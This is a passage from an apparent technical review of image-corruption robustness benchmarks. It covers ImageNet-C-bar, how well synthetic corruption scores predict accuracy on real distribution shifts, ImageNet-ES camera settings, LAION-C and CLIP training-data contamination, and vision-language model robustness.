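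ImageNet-C-bar is deliberately demanding because Mintun and colleagues chose its corruptions for being unlike those in ImageNet-C, rather than at random. A method would probably keep more of its gain on a typical new corruption than on these ten. Mintun and colleagues also did not choose the corruptions for how often they occur, and some, such as concentric sine waves, are rare in camera images.

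### Where the distance measure fails

Mintun and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their measure. It predicts errors poorly for brightness, perhaps because brightness is a single property that varies a lot between ordinary photographs. It doesn't explain AutoAugment's results on fog, nor does it cover every training method. For example, training on stylized images also helped much less on the new suite, even though these images look quite unlike any of the corruptions. The researchers suggest that such training mostly helps with fine-grained corruptions, which are less common in ImageNet-C-bar.

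Using this measure may also have let in a corruption that isn't really new. Blue-noise sampling is far from everything in ImageNet-C by this measure, but the researchers consider it conceptually similar to impulse noise, and every method in the table does better on it than ordinary training. Blue-noise sampling accounts for about three-quarters of Patch Gaussian's gain on ImageNet-C-bar. On the other nine corruptions, Patch Gaussian averages only 0.3 points better than ordinary training.

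### A test set of 15 examples

Mintun and colleagues suggest treating robustness to corruptions as a second learning task on top of classification, with the augmentation operations as its training set and the corruptions as its test set. On this view, ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples, and several augmentation schemes provide only around ten basic operations as training examples.

AugMix's effect on the ten corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar ranges from 1.3 points worse to 25.4 points better, with a mean gain of 5.3 points and a median of 2.6. If the ten were a random sample of possible corruptions, the standard error of the mean gain would be about 2.6 points. Retraining the network changes its average error rate by only about 0.2 points, so the usual reports of variation between training runs leave out most of the uncertainty about new corruptions.

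In ordinary machine learning, researchers with little data keep some of it aside for a final test. Mintun and colleagues recommend doing the same with corruptions, using one set to develop a method and a dissimilar set to test it. They think Hendrycks and Dietterich's four extra corruptions are too similar to the main 15 to serve as the test set. The same objection applies to Pogoncheff and Beyeler's experiment, which transferred robustness from teacher networks to students. The teachers trained on ImageNet-C's main corruptions, and the students were tested on the four extra ones. For example, a student whose teacher had trained on Gaussian and shot noise was tested on speckle noise.

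Researchers have since used ImageNet-C-bar as a second test. *Uniformity First* (2025), which adapts the image model CLIP to corrupted images, chose its settings using four of ImageNet-C's corruptions and reports results on both suites. Choosing held-out corruptions still requires some idea of which ones are alike, and a distance computed with one network is only one way to judge that. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) criticizes most suites for grouping corruptions by benchmark design rather than by how images form. Grouping them by physical cause would let researchers hold out all the corruptions that share a cause, although different causes can produce similar images.

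### Broad augmentation and later tests

The results on ImageNet-C-bar also give some reason for hope. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error rate on these unfamiliar corruptions from 57.7% to 48.3%. Mintun and colleagues attribute this to the variety of operations in the two methods. A network needs only a few training images that resemble a corruption to learn to handle it, and adding unrelated operations does little harm. A scheme with many different operations is therefore more likely to include one that resembles a new corruption.

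Later results partly support this. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on real and computer-generated images, restyled some as paintings, and added further random operations. On Tiny-ImageNet, this raised accuracy by 24.6 points on the original corruptions and by 13.7 on the dissimilar ones. AugMix raised accuracy by 11.5 and 3.0 points on the same two tests, and by 15.0 and 12.0 points on the CIFAR-10 equivalents. How much of a gain carries over therefore depends on the dataset as well as the method.

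*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison on full-size ImageNet. Its method keeps the half of the filters in a network's first stage whose outputs change least when images are corrupted, and replaces the rest with shuffled and flipped copies of the stable ones. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels, and the "modern recipe" combines Mixup with several other kinds of augmentation and much longer training.

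| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Modern recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Ordinary, with stable filters | 74.5 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| AugMix, with stable filters | 74.9 | 68.1 | 75.4 |

AugMix, Mixup and the modern recipe all improve at least as much on the dissimilar corruptions as on the original ones. The modern recipe's improvement is probably due in part to its five-point gain in clean accuracy. The AugMix result differs from what Mintun and colleagues found, but the two aren't closely comparable. The AugMix network here trained for half as many epochs as the original, and its gain on ImageNet-C was much smaller.

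Selecting stable filters improves an ordinary network by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. Adding this selection to AugMix improves results by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but makes them slightly worse on ImageNet-C-bar. The gains carry over better in some cases. With a modern training recipe and a newer network, ConvNeXt, they are about 3 points on both suites.

In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, the same group (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with two methods that keep a network's early layers close to their state near the start of training. They combined each method with five existing techniques, including AugMix and CutMix. All ten combinations improved mCE on ImageNet-C, by an average of 2.7 points. On ImageNet-C-bar, six of the ten got worse, and the average worsened by about 0.2 points.

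The paper calls the gains consistent, based on an average over four corruption benchmarks. But one of them, ImageNetV2-C, appears to apply ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to different photographs. The average therefore counts the familiar corruptions twice, which hides the lack of improvement on the dissimilar ones.

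## Does a corruption score predict accuracy on real shifted images?

The corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar are unlike those in ImageNet-C, but both are made by altering existing photographs with a program. In 2020, two groups tested whether progress on such images carries over to natural shifts, and they reached opposite conclusions. Taori and colleagues found that robustness often carried over little or not at all. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, called ImageNet-C "a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness". The groups used different images and measures, and their results conflict much less than their conclusions.

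### 204 models on unaltered photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, most of them corruptions. The natural shifts included ObjectNet, two sets of video frames, and ImageNetV2, a recreation of the ImageNet test set that three of the paper's six authors had helped collect.

For the 78 models with ordinary training, accuracy on the standard test images predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. A corruption score therefore adds information only if it helps predict which models will do better or worse than that trend, which is what effective robustness measures. For the remaining models, the Pearson correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. A straight-line prediction from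 one quantity would account for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.24 squared). For adversarial attacks, the correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix does far better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on corrupted images, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is −0.1 points, compared with −0.8 for the ordinary network.

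ImageNetV2's photographs aren't especially noisy, blurred or foggy, though, so a method for handling corruptions has little to fix. Nearly all the models have an effective robustness between −1.4 and 2.1 points on this dataset. The correlation was just as weak on ObjectNet (−0.01), but it was 0.61 and 0.52 on the two sets of video frames. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG compression raised its accuracy by 6.3 points on the second set, which comes from YouTube. YouTube compresses its videos heavily, so the frames may have flaws similar to those in the training images.

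Some individual corruptions predicted ImageNetV2 results better than the average across corruptions did. Effective robustness on brightened images had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on brightened images had an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNetV2, about the same as a comparable network without that training (−0.4). Handling brightness well may be correlated with some other property that helps on ImageNetV2, but learning to handle brightness did not itself help.

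Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and even this didn't always work. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million of Google's images had −0.2. Training on subsets of ImageNet, some as small as 1/32 of it, lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness, so the number of images alone probably doesn't affect it, at least for datasets no larger than ImageNet.

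### Artwork, storefronts and real blur

Hendrycks and colleagues built four test sets of real images. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, toys and embroidery. Real Blurry Images has 1,000 photographs that the researchers found by searching Flickr for class names plus the word "blurry". The other two sets cover storefronts and clothing, and each has its own training images.

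The table shows error rates in percent for ImageNet networks, except in the ImageNet-C column, which gives mCE. Every network is a ResNet-50 except the larger ResNet-152.

| Network or training | Clean images | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Renditions | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 76.7 | 63.9 | 58.7 |
| Pretraining on 21,000 classes | 22.4 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 54.8 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
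| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 69.3 | 58.7 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 94.0 | 68.6 | 71.6 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together lower the error rate by 10.7 points on renditions and 7.0 points on real blur. A network trained with both has a slightly higher error rate on clean images than the ordinary network, so better clean accuracy can't explain either gain. This is strong evidence that methods developed on synthetic images can help with real ones.

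Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R to their own tests and confirmed the benefit. On renditions, the combination gave ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 10.2 points and gave ResNeXt-101, a larger network, 11.2 points. It gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. By then the two groups mostly agreed about the measurements, and the remaining question was how far to generalize from them.

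A corruption score can be a poor guide to performance on renditions, as two rows of the table show. AugMix and pretraining on 21,000 classes have almost the same clean error and ImageNet-C mCE. They are also nearly tied on real blur, but AugMix is 3.9 points better on renditions.

The storefront test is more discouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognize 20 kinds of business from Google Street View images taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019. Testing them on images from an older camera or an earlier year made little difference. But on storefronts in France, the ordinary network's error rate rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix lowered the French figure only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Both methods distort the training images, which doesn't show a network how French shops differ in architecture and design.

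For images of clothing, the researchers varied the viewpoint, the zoom, the size of the garment and how much of it was hidden. Most of the gains under these altered conditions were about what they would have expected from each network's improvement under the original conditions.

### Synthetic and real bad weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) studies semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The researchers took models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and tested them on Cityscapes test images with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions applied at severity 3. They then tested the same models on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in fog, rain and snow, and at night.

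They scored the models by mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct map assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If 100 pixels are labeled road in at least one of the two, and 80 of those are labeled road in both, the score for road is 0.8. The final score is the average over the classes.

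The correlation between the mean score on synthetic corruptions and the score on ACDC was 0.759. The researchers conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that there is no need to "go into the wild" to capture shifted images. Their results for individual conditions don't support such a broad conclusion:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
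| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Accuracy on synthetic snow predicts accuracy on real snow well, even though the two look different to a person. Accuracy on synthetic fog does not predict accuracy in real fog well. Synthetic frost is a much better predictor, so a developer who chose the fog corruption because of its name would be using the worse test.

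The result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter and night makes them darker. Brightening at severity 3 may also be too mild to separate good models from bad ones. An engineer who needs a car's cameras to work at night should not rely on scores from this corruption.

### Why the correlations differ

The table shows the main results. The figure for real blur is calculated from the error rates Hendrycks and colleagues published for ten networks.

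| Real images | Synthetic images | Does the measure remove the effect of ordinary accuracy? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Many corruptions | Yes | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | Many corruptions | Yes | −0.01 |
| ImageNet video frames | Many corruptions | Yes | 0.61 |
| YouTube video frames | Many corruptions | Yes | 0.52 |
| Renditions | Many corruptions | Yes | 0.35 |
| Real blur | Four blurs | No | 0.87 |
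| Street scenes in bad weather | 15 corruptions | No | 0.76 |

The two highest correlations come from raw scores. More accurate models tend to do better on every kind of image, which is enough to make raw scores rise together.

Suppose ordinary models are 30 points less accurate on corrupted images than on clean ones, and 10 points less accurate on real shifted images. We can then predict a model's accuracy on either kind of image by subtracting the usual loss from its clean accuracy. Its effective robustness is its actual accuracy minus this prediction.

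| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted | Accuracy, real shift | Effective robustness, corrupted | Effective robustness, real shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 33 | 49 | +3 | −1 |
| B | 70 | 37 | 63 | −3 | +3 |
| C | 80 | 47 | 67 | −3 | −3 |
| D | 90 | 63 | 81 | +3 | +1 |

The two raw accuracies have a correlation of 0.95 and rank the models in the same order, but the correlation between the two effective robustness scores is exactly zero. D has the highest corruption score and is the best model on real images, but it also has the highest ordinary accuracy, which can be measured without corrupted images. If two models had the same ordinary accuracy, the corruption score would not help choose between them.

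Something similar seems to have happened in video research. Gu and colleagues had reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness across video frames and accuracy under colour corruptions. Taori and colleagues used more carefully checked videos and took ordinary accuracy into account, and they found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.5. They also tested a network trained on images with altered colour saturation. Its accuracy fell by only 1 point when they altered the saturation of the test images, compared with 12 points for an ordinary network. But across video frames it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary network.

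Agnihotri and colleagues did not control for performance on clear-weather images, so it is hard to know how much of their 0.759 correlation would remain if they had. If clear-weather performance had a correlation of 0.87 with each of the two scores they compared, that alone could produce a correlation of about 0.76 between them (0.87 × 0.87). *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger study of segmentation and object detection, reports "some correlation" between segmentation models' ordinary performance and their score on the worst corruption. This makes the concern realistic, but the description is too vague to show the size of the effect.

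The result for real blur holds up much better. The adversarially trained network is an outlier with a very high error rate on everything, and without it the correlation rises from 0.87 to 0.94. The other nine networks have clean error rates between 21.7% and 25.4%, which are almost unrelated to their error rates on synthetic blur (a correlation of 0.02). Clean accuracy therefore can't explain why the networks that handle synthetic blur better also handle real blur better. The sample is small, and eight of the nine networks are ResNet-50s, but this is good evidence that synthetic blur is a useful test for real blur.

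The gains are still smaller on real images. DeepAugment and AugMix lower the error rate by 20 points on synthetic blur and by 7 on real blur. Blurry photographs from Flickr may also be hard to classify for other reasons, such as poor light or odd framing, and learning to handle blur won't help with those. A developer could reasonably use the synthetic score to rank these networks, but not to estimate how many more real images they would classify correctly.

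The correlation also depends on which models are included. On renditions, it is 0.35 across all models outside the ordinary group, but 0.76 across those that use robustness methods other than adversarial training. Some adversarially trained networks do much better on renditions than expected from their ordinary accuracy, but have no matching advantage on corruptions. Corruption scores would therefore seem far more informative in a study of data augmentation alone than in one that compared a wider range of methods.

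A low correlation in effective robustness means only that the corruption score adds little to what ordinary accuracy predicts. Better features may still have raised accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and real shifted images together.

### Does similarity decide it?

Mintun and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have disagreed because gains on synthetic corruptions carry over only to real corruptions that resemble the synthetic ones. They mean similarity in a network's representation, as in their minimal sample distance, rather than similarity of name or cause. They did not test this explanation on real corruptions.

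Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Accuracy on synthetic blur predicts accuracy on real blur. DeepAugment improves accuracy on artwork, whose textures differ from those in photographs, but not on French storefronts, where the buildings are different. The fog results would also fit if real fog affected networks more like synthetic frost than like synthetic fog.

But almost any success or failure can be attributed to similarity after the fact. A proper test would measure the distances first and then predict which corruptions will be useful. ACDC suits this test because it pairs its bad-weather images with images of the same places in normal conditions. Researchers could average the change in a network's representation from the clear image to the foggy one, and check whether the corruptions that produce the most similar change best predict performance in fog.

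### Changing the camera settings

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) took an approach between synthetic corruption and collecting new photographs. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them, varying the sensor's sensitivity to light, the shutter speed and the size of the lens opening, with the ceiling lamps on or off. The dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. As in a corruption suite, the researchers know exactly what changed, but the noise and poor exposure come from a real camera.

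They then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways. Basic augmentation alters colours. The camera images come from a separate part of ImageNet-ES, with different pictures and mostly different settings. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuning | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Adding basic augmentation | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
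| Adding basic augmentation, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Adding camera images only | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Adding all of these | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it by 1.3 points on ImageNet-ES, which consists of real camera images. Training on camera images raised accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES and by only 0.8 points on ImageNet-C. Choosing between these methods by ImageNet-C score would therefore have meant picking the one that was less accurate on images from this camera.

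Another of the paper's results conflicts with this one. A ResNet-50 that its developers had already trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% across all manual camera settings, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50, although the two were within one percentage point of each other on the original pictures. The scale of training may explain the conflict, because the fine-tuning experiment used only 1,000 original pictures. The paper also lists the more robust network as pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which could have contributed to its lead. Neither result isolates the effect of the two augmentation methods in full-scale training.

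On ImageNet-ES too, the model with higher ordinary accuracy is not always more accurate on shifted images. SwinV2-T beats EfficientNet-B3 on the original pictures, 90.7% to 88.3%, but scores lower across the manual settings, 63.1% to 66.2%. A corruption score could be useful here if it predicted such reversals, but Baek and colleagues did not report ImageNet-C scores for these models.

Changing the camera settings made more difference than any of the training methods. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 80.1% at the best manual setting and 32.2% with automatic exposure. The researchers chose the best setting using the test results, so a system in practical use would probably score below 80.1%. Even so, an engineer who controls the camera may gain more by adjusting it than by training a more robust network.

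Photographing a glowing screen also differs somewhat from photographing an object. A follow-up dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses printed pictures under six lighting conditions, which *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes as a more realistic test of ambient light. But a print is flat, so it can't show how shadows change the look of a solid object.

### When the real test set is the problem

A low correlation with real accuracy counts against a corruption score only if the real test set is a good one. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question whether many of these test sets are. On many natural-shift benchmarks, models with higher ordinary accuracy also have higher shifted accuracy, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". This is odd if models rely on misleading cues, which should raise ordinary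 accuracy but lower shifted accuracy. They argue that the pattern appears because the benchmarks don't include the harmful changes they are supposed to test. For example, if cows stand on grass in both the training and the test photographs, a model that recognizes grass will do well on both.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that mixing different kinds of shifted images can produce the same pattern. Suppose a test set has 900 images with familiar backgrounds and 100 with misleading ones. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy classifies 75% of the familiar group and 50% of the misleading group correctly, for a total of 72.5%. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy relies more on backgrounds and scores 87% and 20%, for a total of 80.3%. The second model appears more robust to the shift because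 its total is higher, but it makes many more mistakes on the images with misleading backgrounds.

The researchers developed a method to search for such groups and found them in widely used benchmarks. The images within each group also had related content, which matters because a search for exceptions in any large dataset will find some by chance.

Effective robustness measures how far a model departs from a trend line, so if the test set contains few misleading cues, a model that doesn't rely on them gains little. Most corruptions also leave background cues in place, such as the grass behind a cow. A corruption score could therefore correlate closely with a pooled real-world score even if neither reflects failures on misleading backgrounds. Reporting real-image results separately for familiar and misleading backgrounds would reveal these failures.

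## Do these suites still test anything now that models train on web-scale data?

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C for networks trained on about a million mostly clean photographs. Many newer encoders train on hundreds of millions of web images, including some that are out of focus, grainy or repeatedly compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found images similar to those in all four of the benchmark's corruption families (noise, blur, weather and digital).

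A model can score well on ImageNet-C because its features are robust to corruptions it hasn't seen, or because its training data included these corruptions. The difference matters little to an engineer who needs a system to read blurred photographs. But not knowing which explanation applies weakens the argument that a high score means better features, and it makes even DINOv3's very low mean corruption error (mCE) hard to interpret.

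A little exposure may be enough, as it was for impulse noise in Mintun and colleagues' experiments.

### Removing test-like images from CLIP's training data

One way to measure the effect of exposure is to remove the suspect images and retrain the model. Two studies did this with CLIP, which learns by matching images to their captions. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog".

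In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) started from a version of LAION-400M with near-duplicates removed, which had about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training set. They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP representations. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar, so the remaining data was no closer to the test images than ImageNet's training set is.

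They did this for six test sets, including black-and-white sketches and the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R. The table shows accuracy in percent for CLIP models trained from scratch on each version of the data.

| Training data | Images removed | Sketches | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | – | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without images close to the sketches | 8.3 million | 44.8 | 69.4 |
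| Without images close to the renditions | 5.7 million | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Without images close to any of the six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1 | 67.9 |

An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14% on the sketches. CLIP's lead over such a network was about 36 points, and removing the closest images from its training data reduced that lead by only five or six points.

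However, this method removes particular images rather than a whole style. If a test image is a sketch of a dog, the method removes similar dog sketches from the training data but leaves many sketches of cats and chairs. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tried to remove every rendition. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained classifiers on most of these labels, and kept only the images that the classifiers could sort with high precision. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. Using the classifiers, they also found that renditions made up at least 6.4% of the earlier study's filtered training set.

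The next table compares CLIP models trained on 57 million images each. The researchers also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing 13 million natural training images with renditions more than doubled CLIP's accuracy on renditions and hardly changed its accuracy on natural images. So CLIP needs training images in the same style as the test images, but not close copies of them. Natural images also helped, since models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. CLIP therefore seems to benefit from both exposure to the style and generally useful features.

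If blur and noise work the same way as artistic style, much of a web-trained model's ImageNet-C score comes from having seen blurred and noisy photographs. But neither study tested corruptions, and a slightly blurred photograph is much closer to a clean one than a pencil sketch is. A direct test would be to train a model on web images with no visible corruption and evaluate it on ImageNet-C. Filtering the images would be difficult because blur is a matter of degree, and even for artistic style, the strict classifiers left 64% of LAION's images as ambiguous. JPEG compression would be harder still to filter out, since most photographs on the web are JPEG files.

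### Six distortions meant to be new

Li and colleagues changed the test instead of the training data. They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web, accepting that these would look highly artificial.

Mosaic rebuilds a photograph from small pieces of other photographs with matching average colours. Glitched moves parts of the image sideways and pulls the colour channels apart. Vertical Lines redraws the image as short strokes, and Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid. The other two corruptions mostly hide parts of the image. Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures, and Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs. At the strongest setting, each hides more than 90% of the object.

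The test uses 16 broad classes, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", so that people can take it too. Each class has 273 photographs, and each photograph appears with all six distortions at five intensities, for 131,040 images in total. Random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy.

The researchers tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also showed 600 distorted images to each of 19 university students in a dark room, for a total of 11,400 trials. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent, averaged over the five intensities. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers pretrained on tens of millions of images.

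| Observer | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
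| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

The best models now beat the best people on average, a big change from 2019, when Mu and Gilmer described networks as far below human performance. But the lead isn't uniform. EVA-G is 18 to 41 points ahead of the best person on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers, and 2 to 9 points behind on the other three distortions. The human standard is also modest. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" on each is the best of about six students working under time pressure.

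People and models also make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose a person and a model are each right 60% of the time. They would agree on 52% of images by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If they agree on 70%, κ is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38. A κ of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images.

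No model scored above about 0.45 against the human answers. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. But each image got only one human answer, so we can't tell how consistently two people would fail on the same images. If two people scored 0.5 against each other, a model at 0.45 would be quite human-like.

The researchers suspect that models do well on heavily covered images by using whatever background is still visible. The background would be a robust feature in that it still predicts the label, but it isn't a feature people use. A model that relied on it could also fail badly if the background changed.

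To check whether the hardest images could be classified, they fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The gains on stickers and shapes are less certain because their averages don't match the published breakdown by intensity. On the strongest vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Most of the images therefore still contain enough information to predict the class, although the strongest mosaics, at 47.7% after fine-tuning, may not. As with training on MNIST-C's corruptions, the network may have learned to use traces that people can't see.

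### How good is the evidence that they are new?

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. They found web images that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions, models perform worse on LAION-C, and a measured distance between the sets of images also supports the claim.

LAION-C's difficulty is weak evidence that its images are unfamiliar to models trained on web-scale data. A test can also be hard because its images contain little information. A very dark photograph, for example, is hard to classify however many dark photographs a model has seen. The researchers who built LAION-C made it hard on purpose, setting the strongest intensities so that either people or a vision transformer would do no better than chance.

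The distance is better evidence. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which summarizes each set of images by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of its representations:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

"LAION-C: An Out-of-Distribution Benchmark for Web-Scale Vision Models" compares datasets using the Fréchet distance between their image features, which is zero when the features have the same mean and covariance. With a CLIP encoder, the distance was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Both figures include differences in content as well as in corruption, because ImageNet's photographs aren't a random sample of the web. The distance between LAION and clean ImageNet photographs would be a useful baseline.

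FID also compares whole collections, so rare images hardly affect it. If one in every thousand LAION images were a photo mosaic, they would barely move the mean, but a model could still learn from 400,000 of them. Mintun and colleagues preferred the distance to the *nearest* training example for this reason. Some images like LAION-C's surely exist online, since its glitch effect is based on a public program for making glitched pictures. LAION-C is probably less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C, but nobody has established that it is completely new to them.

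The two tests also rank models in a fairly similar order. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, both tests put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.66). That would be surprising if ImageNet-C measured only exposure to blur and noise. But some of the agreement must come from general accuracy, as it does with raw scores on real photographs.

LAION-C gives up realism for novelty. Mu and Gilmer required their corruptions to be realistic, but no camera produces a luminance checkerboard. Realism and novelty are hard to combine, because any corruption common enough to matter in practice is probably on the web already. Li and colleagues present their distortions as a stand-in for unexpected conditions in general, but their comparison with other test sets measures how widely models' scores vary, not whether a model that handles mosaics will also handle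 an unfamiliar kind of lens damage. The distortions may also stop being novel, because the images are public and a future web crawl could include them, even though the researchers ask others not to train on them.

A good fog test still helps a developer find out whether a model can handle fog, whatever the model trained on. Researchers who want to know whether features generalize should prefer an artificial test, provided it stays out of the training data.

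### Multimodal models in 2026

Many current systems connect an image encoder to a language model and answer questions about pictures or video. Corrupting the images tests these systems too, but the results are harder to interpret because the language model can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, measured how much guessing matters. In March 2026 they published tests of 11 open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3, under 133 settings of 49 image alterations. Removing the images altogether lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, a set of questions about what pictures show, but by only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions on academic subjects. A corruption can't do much damage on MMMU-Pro if the picture was hardly helping. They therefore divide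 the loss from a corruption by the loss from removing the image:

$$\mathrm{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{no image}}}\times100\%$$

On MMBench, the strongest upsampling, which changes an image's resolution, removed 65.6% of the benefit of having the image.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, October 2026) connected an image encoder to the language model GLM-5.3 by training only a small network between them. The combined model scored 62.9% on MMMU-Pro with the images and 41.9% without them, a difference of 21.0 points. Moderate changes in noise, brightness and colour saturation did not clearly lower the score, but severe noise lowered it by 21.4 points on most of the same questions, about as much as removing the images.

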